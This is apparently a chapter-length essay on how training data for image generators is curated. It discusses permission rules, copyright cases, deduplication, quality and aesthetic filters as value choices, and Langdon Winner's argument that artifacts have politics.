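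DALL·E 3 was often wrong even when the prompt didn't ask for diversity, and asking for it made the problem worse. Wan and colleagues partly fixed this by having a language model use Wikipedia to find out who took part in the event and add those facts to the prompt. DALL·E 3's score then rose to about 69% with the diversity request still in the prompt, which was higher than its score without the request. Where the added facts conflicted with the request, the facts took precedence, which is presumably what most people on either side of the Gemini dispute would want.

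Wan and colleagues changed only the prompts, but a developer who reweights training data could make a similar distinction. The developer could give more weight to pictures of women captioned "a CEO" without reweighting pictures whose captions name a particular event or year. However, the developer can't find the target for "a CEO" just by looking up facts, because the prompt names no country or date, and someone has to choose those first.

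## Whether permission is needed to use an image

A photograph of a street market that passes every filter for quality, beauty and decency still belongs to someone, usually the photographer, and may show stallholders who never imagined that a company would use it. LAION and the organisers of DataComp collected such pictures from the web without asking their owners.

Including every picture by default is a decision about permission. A developer could instead drop the pictures whose owners object, or keep only those whose owners agree, and each rule would produce a different dataset.

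### Three rules and the silent owners

Under the most permissive rule, a developer excludes only pictures that the law forbids, such as abuse images. Under an opt-out rule, the developer also excludes pictures whose owners have objected. Under an opt-in rule, the developer uses only pictures that are licensed for training or in the public domain, where nobody holds copyright.

Suppose 1,000 people own one photograph each. If 100 of them would object to training, 100 would gladly agree and 800 have never thought about it, the rules work out like this:

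| Rule | Pictures used | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Use unless the law forbids it | 1,000 | Owners who object, by going to court |
| Opt-out | 900 | Owners who object, by registering or signalling a refusal |
| Opt-in | 100 | The developer, by finding owners and getting their agreement |

The main difference between the rules is whether the images of the 800 silent owners can be used. An opt-out rule allows this and an opt-in rule does not, though these owners have neither given nor refused permission.

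The opt-out figure is also right only if every objector manages to opt out. To do so, owners have to know that developers are collecting pictures, find a signal that the collecting software recognises and attach it to every copy. Photographers who sell through an agency can't edit the agency's website, and they may not know who else has reposted their work. If only 40 of the 100 objectors succeed, the developer uses 960 pictures, 60 of them against the owners' wishes. Opting out after training doesn't change the finished model.

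An opt-in rule shifts this work to the developer. Nobody could get permission picture by picture for a dataset the size of LAION-5B, so in practice a developer who wants permission will buy licences from agencies that control millions of pictures, or use collections that are already free to use.

### Arguments for each rule

Developers who defend the permissive rule argue that training doesn't take anything copyright protects. EVOX, a company that licenses car photographs, sued Stability AI, Runway and others over about 104,000 photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports the defence that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". Copyright protects particular photographs but not a way of lighting cars. But developers also copy the photographs themselves to train their models, and they defend that copying as fair use,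 an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Copyright owners dispute this. In a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training doesn't give the works a new purpose and that developers can already buy licences in an established market. The market argument is partly circular, because developers have less reason to buy licences if they can lawfully train without them. Still, existing licences show that it is practical to ask permission for at least some works. According to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), the AI industry is also divided, with Midjourney and Runway supporting OpenAI and some AI startups siding with authors and publishers.

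Artists may object to the use of their work in training even if no output resembles it and nobody owes them a fee. Taylor and colleagues, who found that aesthetic scoring favours websites used by independent artists, call this use "non-consensual inclusion". They point out that these artists have lost jobs to image generators, so their pictures may help build the product that replaces them. A developer could answer that human artists also learn from their rivals' work, but a human artist can't supply millions of customers, so the comparison doesn't show that the effects on artists are similar.

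Some researchers worry about requiring everyone to have a licence. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warns in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash court decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy. Multinationals would then sell AI as a service, and it would still be unsettled how creators give consent and what share of the revenue they receive. For instance, a licence from a photo agency satisfies an opt-in rule even if the agency never asks its photographers for consent and pays them little.

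An opt-out rule is a compromise that keeps most pictures available and lets objectors refuse. How well it protects them depends on how effectively they can refuse. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, asks whether the weaker side in a dispute between press publishers and Google has an effective way to do so. A photographer who does not control the websites that show the pictures is probably in a worse position than a publisher.

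### PD12M, a dataset without copyrighted pictures

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes PD12M, a dataset of 12.4 million image-caption pairs built by Spawning, a company that runs a registry of opt-outs from AI training. Spawning followed the strictest rule and used only images that the source had explicitly marked as public domain or CC0, a declaration by which owners give up their rights.

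Meyer and colleagues excluded most pictures shared under Creative Commons licences because nobody has settled whether an image generator's output can meet the licences' conditions. Many of these licences require users to credit the author, and some require them to share adapted works on the same terms. CommonCatalog, a dataset of pictures under a mix of these licences, has 70 million pictures.

The team collected about 38 million pictures. Of these, 23.1 million came from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons, and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where volunteers post wildlife photographs. The team waited two weeks before copying new pictures from Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist, which accept public uploads, so that the sites' moderators could check them first.

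None of the pictures' web addresses was in Spawning's opt-out registry, which covers about 2 billion addresses. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues cite a Hugging Face analysis that found 25.4% of the addresses in CC3M, an older web dataset, in the registry. Applying an opt-out rule can therefore affect a large part of a dataset, although the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the owners objected, since one large website can account for many addresses.

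After settling permission, Meyer and colleagues still had to make most of the usual curation decisions. They removed 8.7 million scans of text-only pages, along with pictures less than 256 pixels wide or high. They used LAION's NSFW classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, then searched by hand for ethnic slurs and photographic nudity that wasn't artistic. The checks for nudity and slurs flagged fewer than 0.05% of the 38 million pictures, or under 19,000, which they attribute to using moderated sources. When a picture had several copies, they preferred one from a museum or library.

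Finally, they dropped the half of the collection with the lowest aesthetic scores, to match the size of an existing dataset, Conceptual 12M, and not because those pictures were unusable. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* says that the scoring model marked down museum photographs that included rulers and labels, and that it reflects "modern sensibilities", which the company considered useful for sorting old works. People who choose this dataset because it respects ownership therefore still get a selection that favours one group's taste.

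The team generated new captions with a captioning model and deleted from them the names of artists who were still alive after 1954. Otherwise the model might have attached a living painter's name to an old picture whose style resembled that painter's. Users could then have imitated the painter's style by using the name in a prompt, even though the dataset contained none of the painter's work.

The strict rule applied to the pictures in the dataset but not to the tools used to sort them. The NSFW and aesthetic scores both relied on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text from the internet without asking each owner for permission.

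### Which times and places a permission rule leaves out

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that digitised public-domain material over-represents Western countries and older pictures. The pictures are older largely because copyright lasts so long. In the EU, it generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so a photograph taken in 2000 by someone who dies in 2040 remains protected until the end of 2110. A developer who uses only pictures whose copyright has expired will find many of horse-drawn carriages and hardly any of electric scooters. Recent pictures released under CC0 fill part of the gap, but those from iNaturalist show plants and animals more often than offices and kitchens.

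The geographical skew arises instead because institutions with more money can make more of their collections available online. An old photograph of Lagos may be as free of copyright as one of Amsterdam, but it can't enter the dataset until someone has scanned it, established its copyright status and put it online.

A permission requirement can therefore act like any other filter, removing a larger share of some groups' images than of others'. Suppose a pool has 900 street photographs from Amsterdam and 300 from Lagos, and the developer can get permission for 450 of the Amsterdam photographs and 30 of the Lagos ones. Lagos's share falls from 25% to about 6%. Reweighting could restore the share, but the model would still train on only 30 photographs of the city.

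Licensing may not help much, because one contract with a large agency is cheaper than thousands with individual photographers. CLIP filtering already favors agencies' pictures, since images from stock-photo sites pass it at the highest rate.

A developer who cares about representation therefore has a reason to relax the permission rule. But inclusion can also harm the people it is supposed to help. A model trained on more pictures of people in a small religious community can illustrate their weddings better, but it can also produce more convincing fake photographs of them committing crimes. Taylor and colleagues caution that "inclusion" in training data can make the harms of image generators worse.

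Whether people have refused permission affects how to interpret a gap in the data. If a CLIP filter removes photographs from Lagos because their captions are in Yoruba, nobody in Lagos chose that exclusion. But if Lagos photographers have refused to take part, the same gap reflects their wishes, and a developer who ignores their refusal can't claim to be filling the gap for their sake. The case is less clear when an agency refuses on behalf of everyone whose pictures it sells.

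Under copyright rules, permission also often comes from the wrong person, because the picture usually belongs to the photographer rather than the people in it. Taylor and colleagues give the example of Lena Forsén, a model whose *Playboy* picture researchers digitised in 1973 to test image compression. It circulated among computer scientists for decades without her consent, and the engineering association IEEE banned it from its publications only in 2024. Similarly, colonial-era photographs may be in the public domain even though the people in them had no real chance to refuse. Meyer and colleagues accept that copyright status alone doesn't deal with privacy or safety, and they call the assumption that it does the "Creative Commons fallacy".

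As a partial remedy, the platform for the PD12M dataset lets anyone flag a picture for any reason, including privacy. The platform hides the picture at once, and reviewers then either restore it or replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spare public-domain pictures. Replacement removes a picture someone objects to without changing the dataset's mix of subjects much, as long as a similar picture exists, which is more likely for a Dutch canal than for a rare ceremony.

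A developer could improve both consent and representation by paying photographers in Lagos to take new pictures, with the agreement of the people in them. But this costs money, and once the budget runs out, the developer has to make a contestable choice about how much representation to give up for consent.

### What the law has fixed

European Union law comes closest to an opt-out rule. A 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access to them, and owners can't opt out of this. Anyone else may do the same unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners of online works must make this reservation in a machine-readable form.

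The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in a case that tested these exceptions. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. LAION needed the copy to check whether the picture matched its text, so the case was about curation. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION under the research exception. According to Freshfields, it also found that the general exception applied, because the website's opt-out wasn't machine-readable. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

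Other courts have set different standards for opting out. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that a Danish court in 2025 accepted a ban written on an ordinary web page, while an Amsterdam court in 2024 required a form that software could detect and process. Neither case concerned AI training. Under the Danish approach, developers would have to build software that understands refusals written in ordinary language, whereas owners have to learn a technical format under the German and Dutch approaches.

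The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to follow established machine-readable signals, including robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what crawlers may not copy. They also agree to accept complaints from rightsholders and not to bypass paywalls.

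The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which advises the court in a case about Google's chatbot, treats training as copying but concludes that the usual limits on copyright exceptions don't rule out the data-mining exception. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical in this case, so the judges may not answer them.

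In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place there. In 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, holding that Stable Diffusion isn't an infringing copy because it doesn't store the pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal. Even if Getty wins there, the ruling wouldn't decide whether developers may train on its pictures in Britain.

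No American court has yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use. Artists filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in 2023, and the judge has set the hearing on the main legal questions for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are still gathering evidence against Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order requiring Midjourney to give their lawyers all the pictures and captions used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model.

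Courts have ruled both ways on training AI with copyrighted text. In 2025 two lower courts accepted fair-use defences for language models trained on books. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Thomson Reuters' material. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect the reasoning to come up in pending suits.

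These laws set a minimum, and developers can do more. A company in Hamburg can honour a refusal written in plain German even if the courts don't require it to. An American company can apply European opt-outs to all its training data, or remove pictures when the people in them complain. A company can also use only public-domain images, as Spawning did, though the resulting model will represent the nineteenth century better than the present.

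## Telling a value choice from an engineering default

Developers of image generators choose hundreds of settings and copy many of them from earlier projects. Some affect whose photographs a model learns from, while others only affect how fast it trains. An engineering default is a setting that a developer adopts for technical reasons or by habit, without a stated social purpose, but it can still favour one side of a dispute.

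Four questions help to sort these choices:

1. Was there an alternative that met the technical aim about as well?
2. Do the alternatives affect groups or ways of life differently?
3. Do informed people disagree about which effect is better?
4. Does the stated reason hold without assuming a contested aim?

Telling whether a choice carries a contestable value requires comparing specific alternatives, such as a minimum image width of 1,024 pixels and one of 256. The choice carries such a value if the alternatives affect people differently, informed people disagree about which effect is better, and the technical aim doesn't settle the matter. The aim may not settle it because another option would serve the aim about as well, or because people dispute the aim itself.

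### Why one question is not enough

A choice can have many alternatives without being political. A developer can shuffle the training pictures into countless equally good orders, and nobody minds which one is used. But if another option works about as well, the developer can't defend a choice's effects on people as necessary for a good model. Training the same model twice with different random numbers gives slightly different scores, so a gap no larger than that is no reason to prefer either option. How much larger a gap has to be before it matters is a judgement. Pouget and colleagues gained about two points on ImageNet by training only on English pairs, which matters a great deal to some developers and hardly at all to others.

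Affecting groups differently doesn't make a decision a value choice either. Deleting known images of child sexual abuse removes pictures of children far more often than pictures of adults, but hardly anyone objects. If one NSFW classifier flags fewer paintings than another and also catches more pornography, nobody has a reason to prefer the worse one, so choosing it is a mistake rather than a value choice.

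Disagreement makes a setting a value choice only if it is about something the setting changes. People argue about whether image generators should draw nudes, but that doesn't make a rule against corrupted files controversial.

The question about reasons prevents developers from evading the test by defining the aim so narrowly that only one option meets it, for example as the highest possible ImageNet score. An aim also counts as contested if everyone accepts it but people disagree about how much to give up for it, as with sharpness and the rural wedding photographs. By contrast, many developers now remove AI-generated pictures from their training data. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, they justify this on the grounds that such pictures disturb training, not on grounds of taste. Someone who loves AI art could accept that reason, and an experiment could test it.

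### How often researchers give reasons

Published papers often don't explain the social purpose of a technical choice. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 highly cited papers published at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It found that 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% mentioned one without explaining how the work would meet it, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% explained the connection rigorously. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them in passing, and the other 98 didn't mention them.

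Performance appeared as a merit in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

These papers cover machine learning in general, and Birhane and colleagues chose them for their influence, so the percentages may not apply to image curation or to current work. The papers' writers may also have had reasons they left out of a short conference paper. The figures on missing reasons are more reliable than those on values, because pairs of readers agreed more closely about them.

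For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton studied a sample of 114 publications on image datasets. They concluded that dataset makers tend to value efficiency over care, universality over context, and impartiality over openness about their own standpoint. They also found that dataset makers treat work on models as more important than work on data.

Recent reports can be just as brief. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for fine-tuning image generators, keeps generated pictures only if their aesthetic score is above 5.5. It says this "can be considered very high visual quality" but doesn't explain why the threshold isn't 5 or 6.

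When a developer gives no reason, critics should look for the best reason it could have given. Otherwise a developer would automatically fail the test by writing little and pass it by writing persuasively.

### Whether a quality score measures quality

Developers often justify a choice on grounds of "quality", for example by claiming that a filter keeps high-quality pictures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) offers a way to check such claims. In the paper, a "construct" is something people can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and have to infer from things they can observe, such as income. A score has construct validity to the extent that evidence shows it measures the intended construct.

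For example, some American programmes give extra care to patients with complex health problems, and many of the models that choose these patients use the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. A model could therefore predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

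Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Applied to a quality score for images, they lead to these checks:

| Aspect | What to check |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible |
| Content validity | Whether the score covers everything that "quality" is supposed to mean, and nothing else |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other measures of quality that have proved sound |
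| Discriminant validity | Whether it also tracks something unrelated, such as the website a picture came from |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that it wasn't built from |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports what people have good reason to believe about quality |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it |

LAION's aesthetic predictor gives the same file the same score every time, but that consistency doesn't rule out a systematic bias in its scores.

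Agreement between two measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores meant to predict crime may agree because they all use arrest data, which omit some crimes and include some innocent people. Baidu's aesthetic scorer has a similar weakness, because its annotators and its judges had passed the same test of taste.

*BlendFusion* (2026) describes a way to make training pictures with 3D software and filter them with the LAION predictor. It calls the predictor's score an estimate of "perceptual quality" and associates low scores with poor lighting, missing detail and visible errors. But the predictor learned how much people liked pictures, so the evidence supports calling its score only a prediction of certain people's taste.

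A separate score for technical flaws avoids some of this confusion. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an Alibaba Qwen model rates each picture on four scales, including one for aesthetics and another for sharpness and visible errors. But the final filter keeps only the 70% of remaining pictures with the highest aesthetic scores, so it can still remove a sharp but plain photograph. Ratings from an AI model also need supporting evidence, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

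Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about how to measure something from disputes about what it means. If two developers both take "quality" to mean freedom from blur and damage, they can test which score detects these flaws better. If one means "what most customers like" and the other means "a faithful record of how people live", they cannot test which score is right, because they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly instead of hiding them in mathematics.

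### The test applied to eight choices

| Choice | Alternative about as good? | Different effects on people? | Informed disagreement? | Reason holds without a contested aim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Often | None known | No | Yes | Engineering default |
| Minimum resolution | Yes, in early training stages | Probably | Yes, if the minimum is high | Only for a low minimum | Default if low, value choice if high |
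| Removing near-copies | Yes, in which copy to keep | Yes | Little about removal, more about which copy to keep | Yes, for removal | Mixed |
| Keeping only English pairs | Depends on the scale and the tests | Yes | Yes | Only for an English-only product | Usually a value choice |
| CLIP threshold | Depends on the tests | Yes | Yes | Only for plain mismatches | Value choice if strict |
| Aesthetic cut-off | Depends on whose taste counts | Yes | Yes | No | Value choice |
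| NSFW threshold | Sometimes, with a better classifier | Yes | Yes, for lawful pictures | Only for illegal pictures | Value choice for lawful pictures |
| Gender words in captions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Value choice |

The learning rate sets how far training moves the network after each correction. It isn't a curation decision, but it is a useful check on any test for value choices, because a test that classed it as political would be useless. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open image generator, gives a rate of 0.0001 for one experiment and half that for the final model. There is no sign that such a difference changes whom a model depicts. If someone showed that a high rate made models worse at drawing rare subjects in particular, the learning rate would have to be reclassified.

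A minimum resolution is harder to classify. A picture 20 pixels wide is of little use for training, so a low minimum needs no justification. But *LLaDA-Image* (2026) keeps only pictures with more than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in total, even though its first training stage shrinks square crops to 256 × 256. A 600 × 600 picture would have been large enough for that stage. Raising the minimum from stage to stage would keep smaller pictures in training until a stage needs larger ones.

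A minimum resolution can remove many pictures. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a pool of 600 million, of which about 60% belong to the groups with a resolution of 1,024 or higher, so a minimum at that level would remove roughly 240 million. As in the wedding example, pictures from poorer places are probably removed more often, and so are pictures from earlier decades, though by how much is unclear.

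Sometimes a filter meant to improve a model makes it worse. The MOSS-Image team tried one that required pictures to be at least 192 pixels wide and high, and removed any that were very bright, very dark, strongly coloured, low in detail, oddly shaped, watermarked or unnatural-looking. It kept 43% of 1.18 billion pictures. The model trained on them did about as well as the comparison model on one general test and worse on two others. Its score for drawing text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, perhaps because the limits on brightness and detail removed plain pages of black text on white.

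The experiment changed all these criteria together and used one training run for each dataset, so it can't isolate the effect of the pixel minimum. It still gave the team enough reason to drop the filter without any debate about values. The team chose to "annotate rather than filter" by mentioning watermarks, blurred faces and compression damage in the training text so that the model could connect these flaws with words.

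Keeping only English pairs may remove a Chinese poster from the training data altogether, whereas new captions written in English can still describe it. MOSS-Image's captions are mostly English but quote visible text in its original language. In the team's own tests, the model reproduced between 92% and 97% of the Chinese text it had to draw, depending on the text's length. Keeping only English pairs looks like a mistake at small scales, where translated data improved results on both Western and worldwide tests, and like a value choice at larger scales, where doing well on one conflicted with doing well on the other.

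You can't tell much about how strictly a developer filtered images from the CLIP cut-off score alone. Hong and colleagues note that DataComp's rule of keeping the top 30% of image-text pairs meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. The dispute is over how many accurate but low-scoring pairs to discard, and which tests to use in deciding.

Aesthetic cut-offs fail the question about reasons most clearly, because their aim is to favour what certain people like. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes removing pictures with "poor visual appeal" while keeping a variety of styles. Both aims are reasonable, but raising the cut-off puts some of that variety at risk, and someone has to decide when to stop. The choice of scorer matters too. The LLaDA-Image team removes pictures that score below 60 on ArtiMuse, which Baidu criticised for giving high scores to amateur photographs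 of dancing in parks. Two teams that both say they select for beauty can therefore disagree about whether such photographs belong in the data.

People disagree about how many lawful pictures an NSFW threshold should exclude to catch more of the material the developer wants to keep out. OpenAI's reason for a strict threshold is that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. This is a factual claim that supports caution about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that being able to draw a breast for a medical leaflet is dangerous.

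Accuracy, the usual technical standard, doesn't determine whether a caption should mention gender, because "a dentist" and "a female dentist" can both be accurate.

### OpenAI's deduplication test

Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, looks like routine data cleaning. OpenAI tested it for DALL·E 2 because earlier models sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. The company wanted its model to create original pictures by default, and was also concerned about copyright, and about privacy if the data included people's photographs.

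The team first generated pictures from 50,000 prompts taken from the training data, sorted them by similarity to the matching training picture, and inspected the closest matches. It found a few hundred true copies, less than 1%. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had many near-copies in the training data. For example, a drawing of a clock at one o'clock might appear alongside the same clock at two and at three.

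The team sorted the pictures into clusters of similar ones and compared them only within each cluster, because comparing every picture with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Some pairs had ended up in different clusters, so the team repeated the sorting in different ways. With five sets of clusters, the team found 97%.

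Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. The team worried about losing near-copies that differed in meaningful ways. For example, pictures of one clock at different hours might help a model learn to draw the time. The team trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated data. Human raters slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the deduplicated data. When the team repeated its search for copied pictures with the same 50,000 prompts, it found none, even after comparing each result with the whole training set.

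The case for removal is strong because a photographer who fears copying, a person who wants a private picture to stay private and a customer who wants better pictures can all accept it. The main doubt is whether the raters, who compared pictures in general, would have noticed if the model had become worse at drawing clocks or other subjects where small differences matter.

OpenAI's test also didn't address which picture in a group of near-copies to keep. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied this by training three CLIP-style models on LAION-400M, one on all the pictures still available and two on half of them, selected by different methods. The first method, SemDeDup, is common and keeps the picture least typical of its cluster. The second, FairDeDup, compares the pictures with descriptions of 110 groups of people, defined by age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and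 keeps the one closest to whichever group is least represented so far.

The gaps in the table are differences, in percentage points, in how often a model correctly recognised people's roles or occupations.

| | All pictures | Half, SemDeDup | Half, FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: right answer among the top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| COCO: right match among the top five | 63.3% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
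| Average gap between masculine- and feminine-looking people | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Largest such gap for any role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Average gap between middle-aged and younger people | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |

Discarding half the pictures with SemDeDup barely changed accuracy but widened the gender gaps. Its rule for choosing which copy to keep had little technical support, since earlier tests had found that picking one at random worked about as well. A developer who used SemDeDup could have chosen an alternative with smaller gender gaps and nearly the same accuracy.

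But FairDeDup widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people, and it relies on CLIP to infer who belongs to which group. People can reasonably disagree about which groups to include and which gaps matter most. Removing near-copies is therefore largely an engineering matter, but the rule for choosing which copy to keep can reflect a contestable value. These results come from models that recognise pictures, so the effect on image generators may differ.

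### Objections to the distinction

Some people would reject this distinction because they think every choice is value-laden. Scheuerman and colleagues say this of human decisions in general, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that values shape even which kinds of model researchers work on. If that is right, an engineering default may just be an unexamined value choice.

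Even if every choice serves some value, people dispute some values more than others. A good learning rate makes training fast and reliable, which people want whatever they think about nudity or beauty, but they may disagree about a rule on gender words. The difference is one of degree, and new evidence can change how a choice is classified.

Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define even performance and efficiency in ways that tend to benefit those who are already powerful. This may be true of some choices, such as a method that only the richest companies can afford. But the MOSS-Image team found a training method that reached the same error level with about a third fewer steps, which could save money for universities as well as large companies. Whether an efficient method favours the powerful has to be shown case by case.

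An unequal effect doesn't prove that a value was behind it, so the test requires more than counting. Even attributing the effect to a choice requires a comparison, such as the one between OpenAI's filtered and unfiltered models. Both drew more men than women as CEOs, so only the difference between them can be evidence of the filter's effect, and that difference still doesn't show that anyone intended the effect.

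Finally, data that a developer calls unfiltered, and therefore neutral, may still have been filtered in other ways. The MOSS-Image team got better results after dropping a filter, but "unfiltered" in that experiment meant only the absence of that one extra filter. The pictures came from Re-LAION, which had already been checked for sexual content and watermarks, and the team had removed duplicates and rewritten captions. For the final model, the team also removed AI-generated pictures, which together with deduplication cut the collection from about 5 billion pictures to 3 billion.

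The MOSS-Image report describes its approach as preserving "real-world data distributions", but the approach preserved something closer to the mix of pictures in several existing datasets, which other people had already selected from the web. Keeping that mix may well be the best choice for a particular model, but developers need a reason for keeping it, just as they need a reason for filtering.

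## Winner's argument that design can settle social questions

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986; first published in 1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a design can decide a social issue that people would otherwise have to decide through politics. This is a stronger claim than saying that a technical choice can favour one side of a dispute. Winner was writing about bridges, factories and farm machines.

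Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. This covers much more than government, including who gives orders in a factory and who can get to a public beach.

Winner thought the features of machines often made a difference to society. He expected readers to object that only people have politics, so only the social system behind a machine matters. He thought this objection was a useful correction to the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society, but that taken literally, it meant nobody needed to look at the machines themselves.

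### Designs that settle an issue

Winner's first claim is that the design of a thing can become "a way of settling an issue in the affairs of a particular community". His best known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over Robert Moses's Long Island parkways, which Joseph Pitt discussed in defending the neutrality thesis. Some have nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and Winner gives the height of a bus as twelve feet. He takes his account of Moses's motive from Robert Caro's 1974 biography. The beach in question was Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, and Moses also vetoed a railway extension to it.

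The second example comes from Cyrus McCormick II's Chicago factory, which made harvesting machines. In the mid-1880s the company spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines, a largely untested way to make metal castings. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick was fighting the ironmoulders' union at the time. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time it had destroyed the union.

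Winner argues that a design can settle a social question even if nobody intended it to. In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements they couldn't use. Most of the designers had never thought about disabled people, but the designs still kept them out of public life.

Winner's most detailed example of an unintended result is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Pickers used to go through a field three or four times, taking the ripe fruit. The harvester goes through once, cutting the plants and shaking the tomatoes loose. Researchers bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive this handling. The machine saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to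 about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Farm workers and their allies sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few large growers. The university answered that their argument would rule out all research with any practical use. Winner argues that agricultural research had served large farms for decades, so its results tended to suit them. Nobody claimed that the inventors had plotted against small farmers, and two critics of the machine cleared them of this.

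Winner adds that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice, and the original flexibility disappears "for all practical purposes". He therefore compares new technologies to laws and thinks they deserve as much public attention.

### Technologies that call for a form of rule

Winner's second claim is that some technologies require a particular form of rule, or at least go much better with one. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which is so deadly that any country that has one, even a democracy, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships need obedience whoever owns them. Supporters of solar power made only the weaker claim that it suits local self-government, because communities can run the equipment themselves.

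If a technology allows only one form of control, the decision that matters is whether to adopt it, but if it is flexible, later decisions about details matter too. Winner thinks one system can have parts of both kinds. He leaves open whether large industries need a hierarchy of managers, and mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible evidence that they don't. He also warns that people tend to drop moral reasons, such as a worker's right to a say, once someone tells them acting on them is "no way to run a railroad".

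### The first claim as an argument

Winner didn't set out his first claim in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People could have chosen a different design.
2. The two designs would have distributed power or access differently.
3. The choice became hard to reverse.
4. So the design settled the issue.

The best support for the first premise is a comparison of two real designs. Winner cites the historian David Noble, who studied two kinds of automated machine tools, one programmed by recording a worker's movements and the other by numerical instructions. They had similar basic components but different effects on the balance of power between managers and workers. The tomato harvester is a weaker example, because Winner doesn't describe a smaller, cheaper harvester that would have worked. Without one, the alternative was to spend the university's money on something else, so the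 decision to fund the machine settled the issue more than its design did.

The second premise needs evidence of what would have happened without the harvester. The number of tomato growers fell by 85%, but some might have quit anyway. The harvester's price is a reason to think it played a large part in the decline. At a saving of five to seven dollars a ton, a grower would need to harvest about 7,000 to 10,000 tons to recover $50,000, assuming the saving doesn't already account for the price. A large farm could do that much sooner than a small one.

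On the third premise, Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro agreed with Winner. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, quotes him as explaining that legislation can change but "You can't change a bridge after it's up". A bridge can be changed, however, if someone pays for it, and disabled people's campaigns led to the redesign of many things that had excluded them for generations. A design, like a law, therefore settles a question only until someone has the money and power to reopen it.

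A design can settle a social question even if the equipment doesn't last, as long as the result is hard to reverse. McCormick's company scrapped its machines after three years, but the union was still gone.

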